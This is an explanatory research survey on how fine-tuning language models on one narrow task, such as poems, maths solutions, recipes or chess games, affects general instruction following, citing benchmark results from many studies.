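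Training on continuations looks less effective on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions. Xie and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 300,000 continuations by GPT-4o mini and tested it on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 500 difficult questions with those of an earlier GPT-4. The model won 33.3% of the time, while Meta's official chat version, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, won 20.6%. On IFEval, the model trained on continuations scored 36.0% and the official version 76.1%. A judge biased toward long or familiar-looking answers could produce such a reversal. Another model in the same study ran past the length limit on Arena-Hard and still won 50.2% of the time, a result that Xie and colleagues rejected as unrealistic.

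However, the missing instructions explain little of the IFEval gap. Llama-3-8B scored only 38.6% after training on Magpie, a set of 300,000 conversations with real instructions that Llama-3-70B-Instruct had generated. So ordinary instruction data on a similar scale also fell far short of Meta's version, which went through much more extensive tuning.

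## Does training on a single task also produce general instruction following?

The experiments so far used training texts on many subjects, so a model could learn from them what a helpful answer generally looks like. If tuning works by teaching this, a model trained only on poems should write a poem whatever the user asks for. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by training models each on just one of poems, recipes, school maths, Python code or chess games. The models trained on chess answered almost every request with a chess game. The others answered ordinary requests, though not as well as response-tuned models do.

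### Five narrow datasets

*Single-task fine-tuning* uses the same loss and chat template as instruction tuning, but all the training pairs come from one narrow task. Hewitt and colleagues reasoned that this should not produce general instruction following if what matters is the look and variety of good responses. They thought the model would likely either perform its one task on any input or break and produce poor, unpredictable text.

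| Dataset | Examples | Sample input | Sample output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 374 | A request for a function that finds the longest chain in a set of pairs | The code for that function |
| School maths | 1,000 | A word problem about clips that Natalia sold in April and May | 48/2 = 24 clips in May, 48 + 24 = 72 in total |
| Recipes | 1,000 | "Recipe for" and the name of a roast chicken dish | A list of ingredients with hyphens, then the steps |
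| Poems | 571 | "Write a poem called The Phoenix and the Turtle" | Shakespeare's poem of that name |
| Chess games | 1,000 | The ratings of two players, 1639 and 1403 | The moves of a game that ends in checkmate on move 13 |

The maths problems come from the GSM8K training set, and each solution mixes English sentences with calculations. The poems are famous, so the base models may have memorised some of them in pretraining.

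As in the response-tuning experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained each version five times and compared it with the same base model tuned on LIMA. Each update used 64 examples, so even 20 passes through the code dataset took only about 120 updates.

They also chose the number of training passes by how well each model answered their 56 general instructions. A developer who wanted good poems would choose by poem quality instead, and might get a model that handles other requests less well. The scores below therefore come from versions of single-task training chosen to favour general instruction following.

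| Training | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B-Feb2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% ± 0.14 | 4.7% ± 0.57 |
| Python code | 16.9% ± 0.70 | 10.4% ± 1.0 |
| School maths | 23.7% ± 0.74 | 30.3% ± 0.6 |
| Poems | 22.9% ± 0.97 | 21.9% ± 0.48 |
| Recipes | 14.6% ± 0.81 | 21.5% ± 0.86 |
| Chess games | 2.1% ± 0.36 | 6.3% ± 1.1 |
| Response tuning on LIMA | 43.3% ± 1.1 | 43.7% ± 1.7 |

(The paper's introduction gives 23.7% for poems on Llama-2-7B, which is the maths score in its detailed results.)

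Training on maths gave the highest score on both models. Its lead over poems on Llama-2-7B is within the variation between runs, but its lead on OLMo-7B-Feb2024 is more than eight points. The other tasks rank differently on the two models. Recipes scored lower than code on Llama-2-7B but about twice as high on OLMo-7B-Feb2024, where code barely reached the 10% that Hewitt and colleagues associate with reasonable responses. Training on chess did not improve Llama-2-7B, and its small gain on OLMo-7B-Feb2024 could be chance.

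It is unclear which property of a task determines how well training on it produces general instruction following. The code dataset is the smallest, so its weak results may be due more to its size than to code. But training on 571 poems worked as well as or better than training on 1,000 recipes. Maths solutions might work well because they are English sentences that depend closely on the details of the question, but nobody has tested that.

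Even the best single-task models lost most of their comparisons. On Llama-2-7B, maths training closed about 45% of the gap between the base model's win rate and 50%, and on OLMo-7B-Feb2024 it closed about 57%. Response tuning closed about 86% on both. Training on a broad sample of good answers without any requests therefore worked better than training on a thousand request-answer pairs from one task. But the comparison favours response tuning, because those models trained on the same LIMA responses as their opponent. They could pick up its typical length and layout, while models trained on poems or maths had no answers of that kind in their training data, so some of the difference may be stylistic.

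### What the models write

Hewitt and colleagues print one answer from each of the five models to the question "How did US states get their names?" The printed answers from the models trained on code, maths and poems are all in ordinary English prose, with no code, equations or verse. One goes through the states alphabetically, one sorts the names by origin, and one begins a general explanation about geographical features and early settlers.

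The answers also contain obvious mistakes. In one, Georgia is named after "the King of Georgia" and Kentucky after a Colonel James Kent. Mistakes like these are common in models of this size and are weak evidence about whether the model understood what the user wanted.

The model trained on recipes laid out its response like a recipe, starting with a hyphen as every recipe in its training data does, but it listed no ingredients. After the hyphen, it wrote a person's name and a Twitter account, both irrelevant to the question. It then listed states with the origins of their names, mostly correctly, including Delaware after Lord De La Warr and Georgia after King George II.

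The model trained on chess produced a normal opening, 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6, and kept playing.

### Maths style for maths questions

Hewitt and colleagues then asked when the style of the training task does appear. They gave the maths-trained model the instructions from LIMA and measured similarity with an embedding model, which turns texts with similar content into similar lists of numbers. For each instruction, they computed how close it was to the maths problems in the training data, and how much closer the model's answer was to the training solutions than to LIMA's responses.

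When an instruction closely resembled the training problems, the model answered in the style of the training solutions, including their notation for calculations. It answered most other instructions normally, with one small trace of the training. Every solution in the dataset ends with four hash signs and the final number, and the model added endings such as "####1" even to answers that had nothing to do with numbers.

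Hewitt and colleagues describe this pattern qualitatively, and part of it would appear with any competent model. An answer to an arithmetic question will resemble a maths solution whether or not the model was trained on maths. Running the same analysis on a LIMA-tuned model would have shown how much of the pattern comes from the training. The notation is better evidence, because a model would be unlikely to use it without having learned it from this dataset.

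The stray ending suggests that the model learned some behaviors for all inputs and others only for inputs like those in training. In the training data, the hash signs come just before the end-of-sequence token, so the model may have learned to end any text with them. Calculations, by contrast, make sense only after a question that contains numbers. Pretraining had already made them unlikely after a question on a topic such as language learning, and a few hundred fine-tuning updates did not change that.

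Developers who test such a model only on maths problems will see the maths style every time and may wrongly conclude that the model does nothing else.

### Why does chess fail?

Hewitt and colleagues speculate that training on chess games fails to produce general instruction following partly because games begin in so few ways. Many open with "1. e4", so training can make these tokens almost certain whatever the user has written. Under greedy decoding, the model then writes them every time, and the only plausible continuation is a chess game. They did not test this explanation.

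The recipe results both support and complicate the guess. All the recipes begin with a hyphen, and in the printed example the recipe-trained model also began with one but still answered the question. A hyphen can introduce almost any list, so the model can go on to answer the user's request after writing one, which it can't do after writing the first move of a chess game. If the guess is right, an opening blocks instruction following only if it is both predictable and specific to the task.

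Aside from openings, chess also differs from the other tasks in that its input is a pair of ratings rather than a request in English, and its output is not ordinary language. Because the moves of a game depend very little on the ratings, the model can reduce its training loss almost as far by ignoring the user's text, and a model that has learned to do this will not follow instructions.

Simple experiments could separate these explanations. One would cut the first ten moves from every game, which would vary the openings but leave everything else the same. Another would keep the openings and replace the ratings with an English description of the game to play.

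### What the pairs still teach

Although the tasks are narrow, every training example in these datasets has a request after the user tag, followed by a response after the assistant tag that fulfills the request and then ends. The model is trained on this pattern hundreds of times. The pattern isn't specific to poems, so a model could learn it from poem titles and apply it to a request for travel advice.

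Response tuning removes the pairing of instructions with answers but keeps a wide range of answers, while single-task training keeps the pairing and narrows the range. Together, the results show that neither the pairing nor the wide range is necessary by itself, but a model might still need at least one of them to learn to follow instructions. Training on poems without their titles would remove both, but Hewitt and colleagues did not try this.

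The chess models show that the pairing is not enough to produce general instruction following. Their training data had the same tags, the same alternation between user and assistant, and the same end-of-sequence token, but they still wrote chess games.

### Other models trained on one task

An earlier study found that training on one task could sometimes replace training on many. In *Exploring the Benefits of Training Expert Language Models over Instruction Tuning*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained 296 versions of a 3-billion-parameter T5 model, each on a single task, meaning one dataset with one prompt wording. They compared these with T0-3B, the T0 model of the same size, which was trained on all the tasks together. Seven of the 296 had a higher average score than T0-3B on 11 datasets that none of the models had trained on. The best, trained on multiple-choice questions about short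 everyday stories with a prompt format called "no prompt text", averaged 54.6%, compared with 51.4% for T0-3B.

This result is weaker than it first appears. The model was picked from 296 for its test scores, so part of its lead may be luck, although it also beat T0-3B by 1.3 points on 13 further datasets. Its lead on the original tests came from three datasets that involve choosing how a passage or situation continues, which is close to its training task. On the other eight, it averaged 46.3%, against 47.3% for T0-3B. Jang and colleagues also scored these tests by checking which listed option the model gave the highest probability. The model never had to write an answer, so a base model's usual failures, such as continuing the question or never stopping, could not affect the score.

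In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 3B on one dataset at a time, using 10,000 examples and LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. Each trained version then wrote answers for ten datasets, and a larger Llama model judged whether they matched the correct ones. The table shows some of the results.

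| Training | School maths | Code | Sentiment of product reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8% | 21.6% | 63.6% |
| School maths | 45.0% | 20.5% | 46.1% |
| Arithmetic with large numbers | 13.4% | 21.7% | 57.9% |
| Code | 19.2% | 29.4% | 70.9% |
| Sentiment of product reviews | 14.6% | 21.8% | 92.7% |

Training on code nearly doubled the score on school maths, but training on maths slightly lowered the score on code. Training on code also improved school maths more than training on arithmetic did. Krishna and colleagues attribute this partly to answer length. The arithmetic answers are very short, and a model trained on them tends to write shorter answers to other questions, while code answers are closer in length to a worked maths solution.

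The model trained only to label reviews also improved at maths, from 9.8% to 14.6%. Its training contained no calculations, so it more likely became better at giving a definite answer than at arithmetic. This would fit the findings of Hewitt and colleagues, although the gain is small compared with the gain from training on maths.

A model trained on a single task can pick up accidental patterns in its dataset and apply them to other tasks. About 20% of the original product reviews were negative. When Krishna and colleagues raised this share to 50%, the resulting model's accuracy on film reviews fell from 77.2% to 57.8%, because it labelled too many of them negative. They suspect that it had learned to associate length with negative reviews, since the negative product reviews were longer. Some of the other single-task models did much worse than the base model outside their own task, and a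 model trained to compare the meanings of two sentences scored only 5.9% on the product reviews.

A larger comparison by Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, is more relevant to general helpfulness because it included MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. They trained 12 base models, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples from one dataset at a time, and report results mainly for ten of these models on 12 tests. The general chat datasets Alpaca and UltraChat helped most consistently. The maths datasets mainly improved maths, while one of the two code datasets improved a wider range of tests. Academic tasks from the FLAN collection lowered most scores.

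The order of code and maths is the reverse of what Hewitt and colleagues found, but the two studies used different datasets and measures. Most of the 12 tests check for a correct answer in subjects such as maths, code and general knowledge, whereas AlpacaEval mainly measures how helpful an answer seems. The results also varied considerably between base models. A ranking of tasks from two models is therefore unlikely to hold in general.

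Harada and colleagues found that the best predictor of improvement was *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is under the base model. Datasets with lower perplexity gave larger gains, and how closely the training data matched the test in subject mattered less. This could help explain why a few hundred famous poems worked so well for Hewitt and colleagues, since a text the model has partly memorised has low perplexity and training on it changes the model little. Nobody has measured the perplexity of their five datasets.

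In another analysis, Harada and colleagues tracked three base models, including OLMo-7B, through ten training passes over each dataset. They recorded the probabilities that each version assigned to 1,950 sampled test items and plotted the versions on a two-dimensional map. The versions of each model moved toward a common region whatever the dataset, which the researchers interpret as a shared instruction-following direction. If so, maths, code and chat data all change a model in partly the same way. But such maps distort distances, and the shared movement may partly reflect the models adapting to the question-and-answer template that all the training examples used.

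### One language instead of one task

Training data can also be narrow in language while covering many kinds of request. Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, translated 4,640 English instruction-response pairs, including LIMA's 1,000, into 11 other languages. They trained a separate copy of Google's PaLM 2-S on each language and tested every copy in all 12. Each copy's responses were compared with those of the copy trained in the test language. A tie counted as half a win, so a score of 50% again means equal quality.

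All the copies followed instructions in languages they had not trained on. The copy trained on English had the highest average score. The one trained on Hindi had the lowest, but still scored over 30% in 9 of the 11 other languages. These scores are higher than most single-task scores, as expected, because the training data still included the full variety of requests and answers.

The models also replied in the language of the instruction. One trained only on Hindi answered a Spanish question in Spanish, much as a model trained on poems answers a question about state names in prose. But this depends on the base model. Earlier studies found that tuned models sometimes answer in the wrong language, and Shaham and colleagues think PaLM 2 avoids this because it was pretrained on many languages, while the first LLaMA models were pretrained mostly on English.

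Replacing 40 of the English examples with examples in other languages considerably improved transfer, raising scores in those languages and in languages absent from the tuning data. With three or four languages in the training set, the average score in unseen languages was close to 50%.

*XL-Suite* (2025) describes a related case, in which models were trained on pairs where the response was in a different language from the instruction and never in English. The models still improved at answering English instructions in English, so they must have combined what they learned from the non-English responses with their existing ability in English.

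### Newer base models

Most of the base models in these experiments could barely follow instructions before tuning, so they had a lot of room to improve. Some newer base models have less. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base scored 69.2% on IFEval without any further training. That is not far below the 76.1% scored by Meta's official chat version of Llama-3-8B, although the two figures come from different studies that may have scored the test differently.

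They then trained it only on maths problems. Two versions were trained on solutions written by a larger Qwen model, with long reasoning in one version and without it in the other. A third used *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes its own attempts and training makes the correct ones more likely. The table shows scores on IFEval and on MATH500, a set of competition-style maths problems.

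| Training on maths | MATH500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 69.2% |
| Solutions with long reasoning | 85.0% | 42.3% |
| Solutions without long reasoning | 77.2% | 41.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 87.8% | 70.0% |

Training on either kind of written solution improved the model's maths but lowered its IFEval score by more than a third. Maths was the best of the five tasks for Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B-Feb2024, but the same general kind of training did harm here. One obvious reason is that this model already followed instructions, so it had little to gain from implicit instruction tuning and more to lose. Another is the measure, since a lower IFEval score does not have to mean less helpful answers. Huan and colleagues did not run AlpacaEval. Hewitt and colleagues had also chosen the length of training by how well the model answered general requests, which Huan and colleagues did not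 do.

Reinforcement learning on the same problems left the IFEval score almost unchanged. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), however, found that reinforcement learning on about 8,000 maths problems significantly improved base models' IFEval scores, and also improved their scores on tests of general and scientific knowledge. The models were given no written solutions and learned only from their own attempts and whether the final answers were right. Maths training can therefore improve instruction following even without example responses.

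Huan and colleagues offer an explanation of why the two methods differ so much. They compared the probabilities the models assigned to each next token before and after training. Training on another model's solutions changed these probabilities far more than reinforcement learning did, including on requests unrelated to maths. Another model's solutions contain many tokens that the base model would not have chosen, and training has to make all of them more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the correct attempts itself, so the probabilities have to change much less.

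## When does narrow training fail to generalise?

Several studies seem to contradict the single-task results. In one, small models trained on too few different instructions never learned to follow new ones. In another, a model tuned to output "True" or "False" gave those answers to trivia questions. In others, maths training made models worse at obeying simple constraints.

Differences in what each study trained and measured explain most of the conflict between their results. Narrow training tends to generalise when pretraining has already taught the skill that a new request needs, when the training outputs vary enough, and when the test measures whether answers are reasonable rather than whether they comply exactly. Of these three factors, only the kind of test has been compared directly on the same models. The evidence for the other two comes partly from comparing studies that also differ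 in other ways. The amount of training matters too, and several teams have varied it directly, but more training doesn't always make generalisation worse.

### Learning a new skill or using an old one

In *Only-IF*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) reduced instruction following to a task they could fully control. Each instruction was a rule such as "replace *iss* with *art*", and the model had to apply it to the first match in a string, turning "mississippi" into "martissippi". They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on a million examples and varied the number of different rules, so more rules meant fewer examples of each. They tested the models on rules that were not in the training data.

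Models trained on fewer than 300 rules failed on new ones, however many examples of each rule they had. Models trained on more than 1,000 rules succeeded, even with very few examples of each. An earlier version of the study, *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024), puts the sharp change at around 400. In a harder variant, the model had to return the string unchanged when a rule did not apply. Models trained on only a few rules copied every string, and models again needed about 400 rules before they could apply new ones.

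Training on many similar rules was not enough for generalisation. When every rule involved the same kind of pattern, such as letters repeated three times ("aaabbbccc"), accuracy on less restricted rules was zero. Mixing three kinds of pattern solved this, but only with more than 500 rules. With 1,000 rules, performance still fell steeply if a few of them dominated the data, but with 10,000 or more, this imbalance hardly affected performance.

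The GPT-2 models that showed these thresholds started with no knowledge, so the training examples had to teach them what a rule is and how to apply it. Llama-2-7B could already write explanations and recipes before Hewitt and colleagues tuned it. This difference is probably the main reason Llama-2-7B could learn from poems to answer questions about state names despite the thresholds seen in GPT-2, though nobody has run the same narrow training on a pretrained model and an untrained one.

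Pretrained models still need varied training data when the task is new. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to replace a word in a sentence and then encrypt the new word by shifting its letters along the alphabet. When trained on few different instructions, the model handled only the sentences that needed no change. In *Only-IF*, they also trained Mistral-7B to rewrite algebraic expressions according to a given rule. With the number of examples fixed at 50,000, training on more distinct rules gave better results on unseen rules. Neither experiment showed a threshold as clear as the one for the small models.

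*Amuro and Char* (2024) comes closest to testing the effect of pretraining directly. It fine-tuned OLMo checkpoints from different stages of pretraining. The performance of early checkpoints depended heavily on the test using the same format as the tuning data, which suggests that the ability to follow differently worded instructions develops later. The experiment measured sensitivity to format but did not test whether training on one task generalises to others.

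### Outputs that all look the same

After fine-tuning on one task, even a fully pretrained model can perform that task on any input. In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned mT5, a 13-billion-parameter Google model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with "True" and "False" as the only possible outputs. They also tested the model on trivia questions, each preceded by a worked example. After 300 updates, it answered 90% of them with "True" or "False". After 500 updates, it gave one of those two answers to more than 99% of requests to translate English into German. The researchers call this *format specialisation*.

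Wang and colleagues showed that the model learned the format before it learned the task. They compared the dataset with a copy whose labels were shuffled, so that a model could learn the format from it but not the right answers. At the start of training, the two datasets pushed the model's parameters in almost the same direction (cosine similarity close to 1). After 400 updates, the similarity had dropped to about 0.2.

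They then tried to keep the format out of the model's parameters. First they froze the model and trained a *soft prompt*, a short series of adjustable vectors placed before the input, which learned most of the format. Next they froze the soft prompt and trained the model with it attached. They removed the soft prompt for other tasks.

Ordinary and two-stage fine-tuning both reached about 92% on the True/False task. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered trivia accuracy from 17.6% to 0.15%, while two-stage fine-tuning left it unchanged. Nearly all the damage therefore came from the format rather than the narrow subject. Two-stage training on English–French translation also improved the model's English–German score, from 8.8 to 15.6, whereas ordinary training lowered it to 0.2.

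*Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Llama-2 scored near zero on tasks that require writing text after it was trained on 2,000 classification examples. The prompts for all the tasks began with the same symbols, which may have led the model to treat every input as its training task. With different prompts, a model trained to classify product reviews began to produce usable news summaries.

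Poems and maths solutions worked much better than these labels, and variety in the outputs is a more likely reason than the amount of training. Poems and solutions vary from the first words onward, while a classifier's outputs are nearly identical. The chess games fit this pattern. The amount of training does not explain the gap, because Hewitt and colleagues' thousand-example datasets took roughly 80 to 310 updates, and mT5 was already answering trivia questions with labels after 300.

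That conclusion still rests on comparing studies that used different models, prompts and learning rates. Nobody has kept the task fixed and changed only how similar the outputs are. The model that Krishna and colleagues trained only to label reviews is also a counterexample, because it became slightly better at maths.

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, but narrow training can disrupt this. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on answers without reasoning stopped producing properly formed reasoning, including on subjects outside the training data. The size of the effect depended on whether the training examples contained an empty reasoning block or no block.

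A model may keep its underlying ability even when narrow training lowers its test score. In *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation* (2026), training the reasoning model OpenThinker on summarisation lowered its score on the maths test MATH500 from 84.8% to 14.7%. Merging the tuned model with the original raised the score to 83.3%. Olmo3, which kept its reasoning behaviour, lost much less.

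### A helpful answer or exact compliance

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, a set of 420 maths problems with one to three added constraints like those in IFEval. The best of 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, met all the constraints in only 50.7% of the problems. To test whether maths training caused the failures, Fu and colleagues also trained several base models. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B.

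| Training on maths | All constraints met | Average maths score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Worked solutions | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| Worked solutions, then reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 32.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with a small reward for format | 14.5% | 24.8% |

After training on worked solutions, Qwen2.5-7B met the constraints in 33 problems, down from 67. The other three base models met them in at most 10% of problems before training, so they had little compliance to lose, and their counts fell by nine problems or fewer. The evidence for a general loss of compliance is therefore weaker than the Qwen2.5-7B result suggests.

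Some failures come from long reasoning between the constraint and the answer. When Fu and colleagues repeated the constraint at the end of the reasoning, Qwen3-32B's compliance rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, while the share of problems it solved fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The model could therefore obey many of the constraints it had ignored. The trade-off extends beyond maths models. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) found that adding even self-evident constraints made general-purpose models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, worse at their tasks.

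Mistral-7B followed instructions poorly after Zhang and colleagues trained it on UltraInteract, a dataset of maths, code and logic problems. It scored between 22.0% and 25.3% on IFEval, and using 80,000 examples instead of 20,000 made no difference. Replacing part of the dataset with general instruction data raised scores to between 30.6% and 46.7%. Without a score for the untuned model, it is unclear whether the narrow data did harm.

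Replacing some code examples with general ones also improved a code model. The model averaged 67.1% on programming tests when trained on 18,000 code examples and 2,000 general ones, compared with 64.2% when trained on 20,000 code examples and 66.4% on 75,000. The benefit almost disappeared when general examples made up a quarter of the 20,000.

Hewitt and colleagues measured helpfulness, while MathIF and IFEval measure exact compliance. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two directly by training base models on about 20,000 maths examples and testing them on both IFEval and AlpacaEval's instructions. For AlpacaEval, another model scored how good each answer was.

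| Training | Qwen3-14B: IFEval | Qwen3-14B: AlpacaEval | InternLM2.5-20B: IFEval | InternLM2.5-20B: AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 0.53 | 51.1% | −0.84 |
| Maths with long reasoning | 68.9% | 1.42 | 46.9% | 0.93 |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 71.7% | 2.11 | 52.6% | 1.23 |
| Short human-written solutions | 52.8% | −0.45 | 39.1% | −1.55 |
| An arithmetic game with long reasoning | 61.3% | 1.36 | 39.6% | 0.40 |

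Training on the arithmetic game, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, made both models more helpful and less compliant. Training on maths with long reasoning had the same effect on InternLM2.5-20B. Narrow training can therefore look like implicit instruction tuning on a test of helpfulness and like damage on a test of compliance, so the MathIF results don't contradict those of Hewitt and colleagues.

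The quality of the solutions also mattered. Training on the human-written solutions, which answered the same maths problems but often skipped steps, lowered every score in the table. Training on clean solutions without long reasoning raised every score, so maths-only training can also improve exact compliance.

### How much training, and how fast?

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite result with the same base model in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They also trained Qwen3-14B-Base on maths solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, with the same peak learning rate as Ren and colleagues, but the base model's IFEval score fell from 66.2% to 22.0%. Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that was already instruction-tuned, fell from 69.3% to 23.9%.

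Much of this drop looks like format specialisation. On HaluEval, which requires a "Yes" or "No", both models scored 0.0% after training. Guessing would score higher, so they can't have been answering in the required form. Cheng and colleagues scored MC-TACO, a test of common sense about time, by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, so the models did not have to write anything. Qwen's score on this test rose from 50.0% to 66.7%, and Gemma's fell only from 76.5% to 67.4%.

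The length of training may explain part of the disagreement. Cheng and colleagues stopped after one and a half passes through the data, and Ren and colleagues after eight. In the longer runs, Qwen3-14B's IFEval and AlpacaEval scores first fell below those of the untuned model, then recovered and exceeded them. Its responses became very long during the dip and shorter as the scores recovered. Testing after one pass can therefore make narrow training look more harmful than testing after several. But Ren and colleagues also tried a single pass with smaller batches, which gave 59.8% on IFEval, so stopping early is unlikely to explain a score as low as 22.0%.

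Model size also affected the recovery. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model ended with broad gains, while the 1.7-billion-parameter version gained little or got worse on every test.

Too much training can also hurt performance. When Ren and colleagues doubled the learning rate, kept it constant and made 16 passes, scores fell on most tests, including maths. But a lower learning rate weakened the results after one pass, probably because the model had made less progress through the dip.

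Low learning rates seem more useful when the starting model already follows instructions. *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation* (2026) tried many settings for training Qwen3-8B on one subject. Five runs beat the original model on both the new task and the general tests, and most of them combined a low learning rate with a small scaling factor for the added LoRA matrices. Hewitt and colleagues also used low learning rates, 0.00001 for Llama-2-7B and 0.000003 for OLMo-7B-Feb2024. The two 2026 maths studies used 0.00005. Nobody has tested whether the single-task results would hold at that rate.

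Reinforcement learning usually reduces compliance less than training on written solutions does, as Huan and colleagues found. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, it lowered IFEval scores by 6.6 points for Qwen and 1.2 for Gemma. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a negligible loss when other developers applied reinforcement learning to models already trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers.

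Training on maths solutions can make answers too long, but other narrow datasets make them too short. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), Qwen3-4B's average response on IFEval shrank from 1,721 to 572 characters after training on one such dataset, which may explain part of its lower score. When Shi, Kou and Zhou fine-tuned instruction-tuned models on new facts in *InstructReplay* (2026), scores for instruction following, reasoning and code fell by 35 points on average. The models' answers were at most half as long as before, and those whose length changed most failed most often.

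Shi and colleagues prevented most of the loss of general ability by having the original model answer a set of general instructions once, then keeping the tuned model close to those answers during training. Across three model families and two subjects, this reduced the average drop on five general tests from 28.1 points to 2.4, and the models learned the new facts just as well.

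## How small a change to the model's output is enough?

Three handwritten rules, with no training, bring Llama-2-7B to about the same win rate as the best single-task fine-tuning. One rule makes the model more likely to stop as its answer gets longer, another discourages repetition, and the third changes the probabilities of 15 tokens. Hewitt and colleagues wrote these rules to help explain why such different kinds of training all produce instruction following. If a simple change to a base model's probabilities is enough, many kinds of training might make a sufficient change by accident.

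### How many tokens does tuning change?

The idea builds on *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), in which Lin, Ravichander and colleagues measured how often a tuned model and its base version would choose different tokens. They gave 1,000 instructions to the chat version of Llama-2-7B and recorded its greedy answers. For each token in an answer, they gave the base model the instruction and the answer up to that point, then checked how highly it ranked that token.

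The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions, and second or third at another 14.5%. Across the three model pairs Lin and colleagues tested, only 5% to 8% of tokens ranked lower than third. *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated the analysis on models fine-tuned on worked reasoning and found similar proportions, with 78.9% of tokens ranked first and 5.5% below third.

The tokens that changed most were largely stylistic, such as greetings and thanks, words like "However" and "Remember", the openings of lists, and words used in refusals and safety warnings. The facts mostly came from tokens that the base model would have chosen anyway. In one answer about dogs, these included "Chihuahua" and details of the breed's weight and length. Lin and colleagues took this as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

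The method makes the two models look more alike than they are in use, because the base model always continues text that the chat model has written. After an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The", an answer is the natural continuation. A base model writing alone has no such opening and would soon write something different. Even if the disagreements were spread evenly, its first 20 tokens would all match the chat model's less than 1% of the time (0.777 to the power of 20), and the disagreements are actually concentrated near the start, where they most affect what follows.

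Counting tokens also gives every difference the same weight. If a base model matched every token of a 200-token answer but failed to stop at the end, the two models would differ at only one position in 201, yet the base model could go on to produce pages of unrelated text.

### A prompt with three examples

Lin and colleagues reasoned that if tuning mostly changes style, a prompt might be enough to supply that style. Their method, URIAL, puts the same 1,011-token text before every request. The text describes a helpful and honest assistant and gives three example questions with carefully written answers. The answers all open in a friendly way. Two use numbered lists, and the third declines a harmful request and suggests something better.

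GPT models graded the answers to 1,000 instructions from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 with a plain template and 4.33 with URIAL, close to its chat version's 4.47. Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, higher than its official tuned version's 4.44. Ordinary examples in a plain style raised Llama-2-7B's average only to 3.18.

URIAL did less well in a later comparison. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested it with nine base models on MT-Bench, and each averaged a lower score than the developer's tuned model. The gap was small for Llama-2-70B (7.11 against 7.20) but large for Llama-3-70B (6.40 against 8.74). URIAL did particularly badly on follow-up questions, probably because its examples contain none. When Zhao and colleagues added a second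 question and answer to each example, Llama-3.1-8B's score on follow-up questions rose from 5.31 to 6.44.

They also found that the settings for generating text mattered a lot. URIAL's code used greedy decoding with a penalty on repeated tokens, which Lin and colleagues had not discussed. With these settings and no examples, the base version of Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first questions of MT-Bench, against 7.00 with URIAL. Most of the model's apparent ability to follow instructions on this test therefore came without any examples.

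On AlpacaEval, however, the same base model won only 2.9% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo with no examples, 12.0% with one example and 12.5% with three. Sensible decoding may be enough for a respectable score when a judge grades one answer at a time, but not for winning a direct comparison with a strong model.

If the examples include questions, the answers also have to match them. Pairing each answer with the wrong question lowered Mistral's MT-Bench score from 6.99 to 5.04. Leaving out the questions hardly affected the score, as An and colleagues' work with response-only prompts would suggest.

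### Why a few changes may still be hard to make

Even if tuning changes few tokens, it may be difficult to work out which ones to change and what to replace them with. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to chess. A weak program might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but identifying the other 5% and finding better moves could require nearly all of the strong program's skill. They add that Lin and colleagues' models disagreed on 22.3% of tokens, which is not a negligible share.

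Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) found in *Nudging* that base models tend to be uncertain where tuning would change their choice of token, which makes these positions fairly easy to identify. Flagging every position where the base model's most likely token has a probability below 50% would mark about 11% of all positions and catch more than 80% of those where the base model ranks the tuned model's choice below third.

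Fei and colleagues had a smaller, already tuned model supply the next word whenever the large base model became uncertain. The large model then continued. In one example, Llama-2-70B was asked how many of 43 students had not made a basketball team if 26 had. On its own, it immediately gave the wrong answer, 21. When the small model supplied phrases such as "So, let's", the large model reasoned step by step and reached the correct answer, 17.

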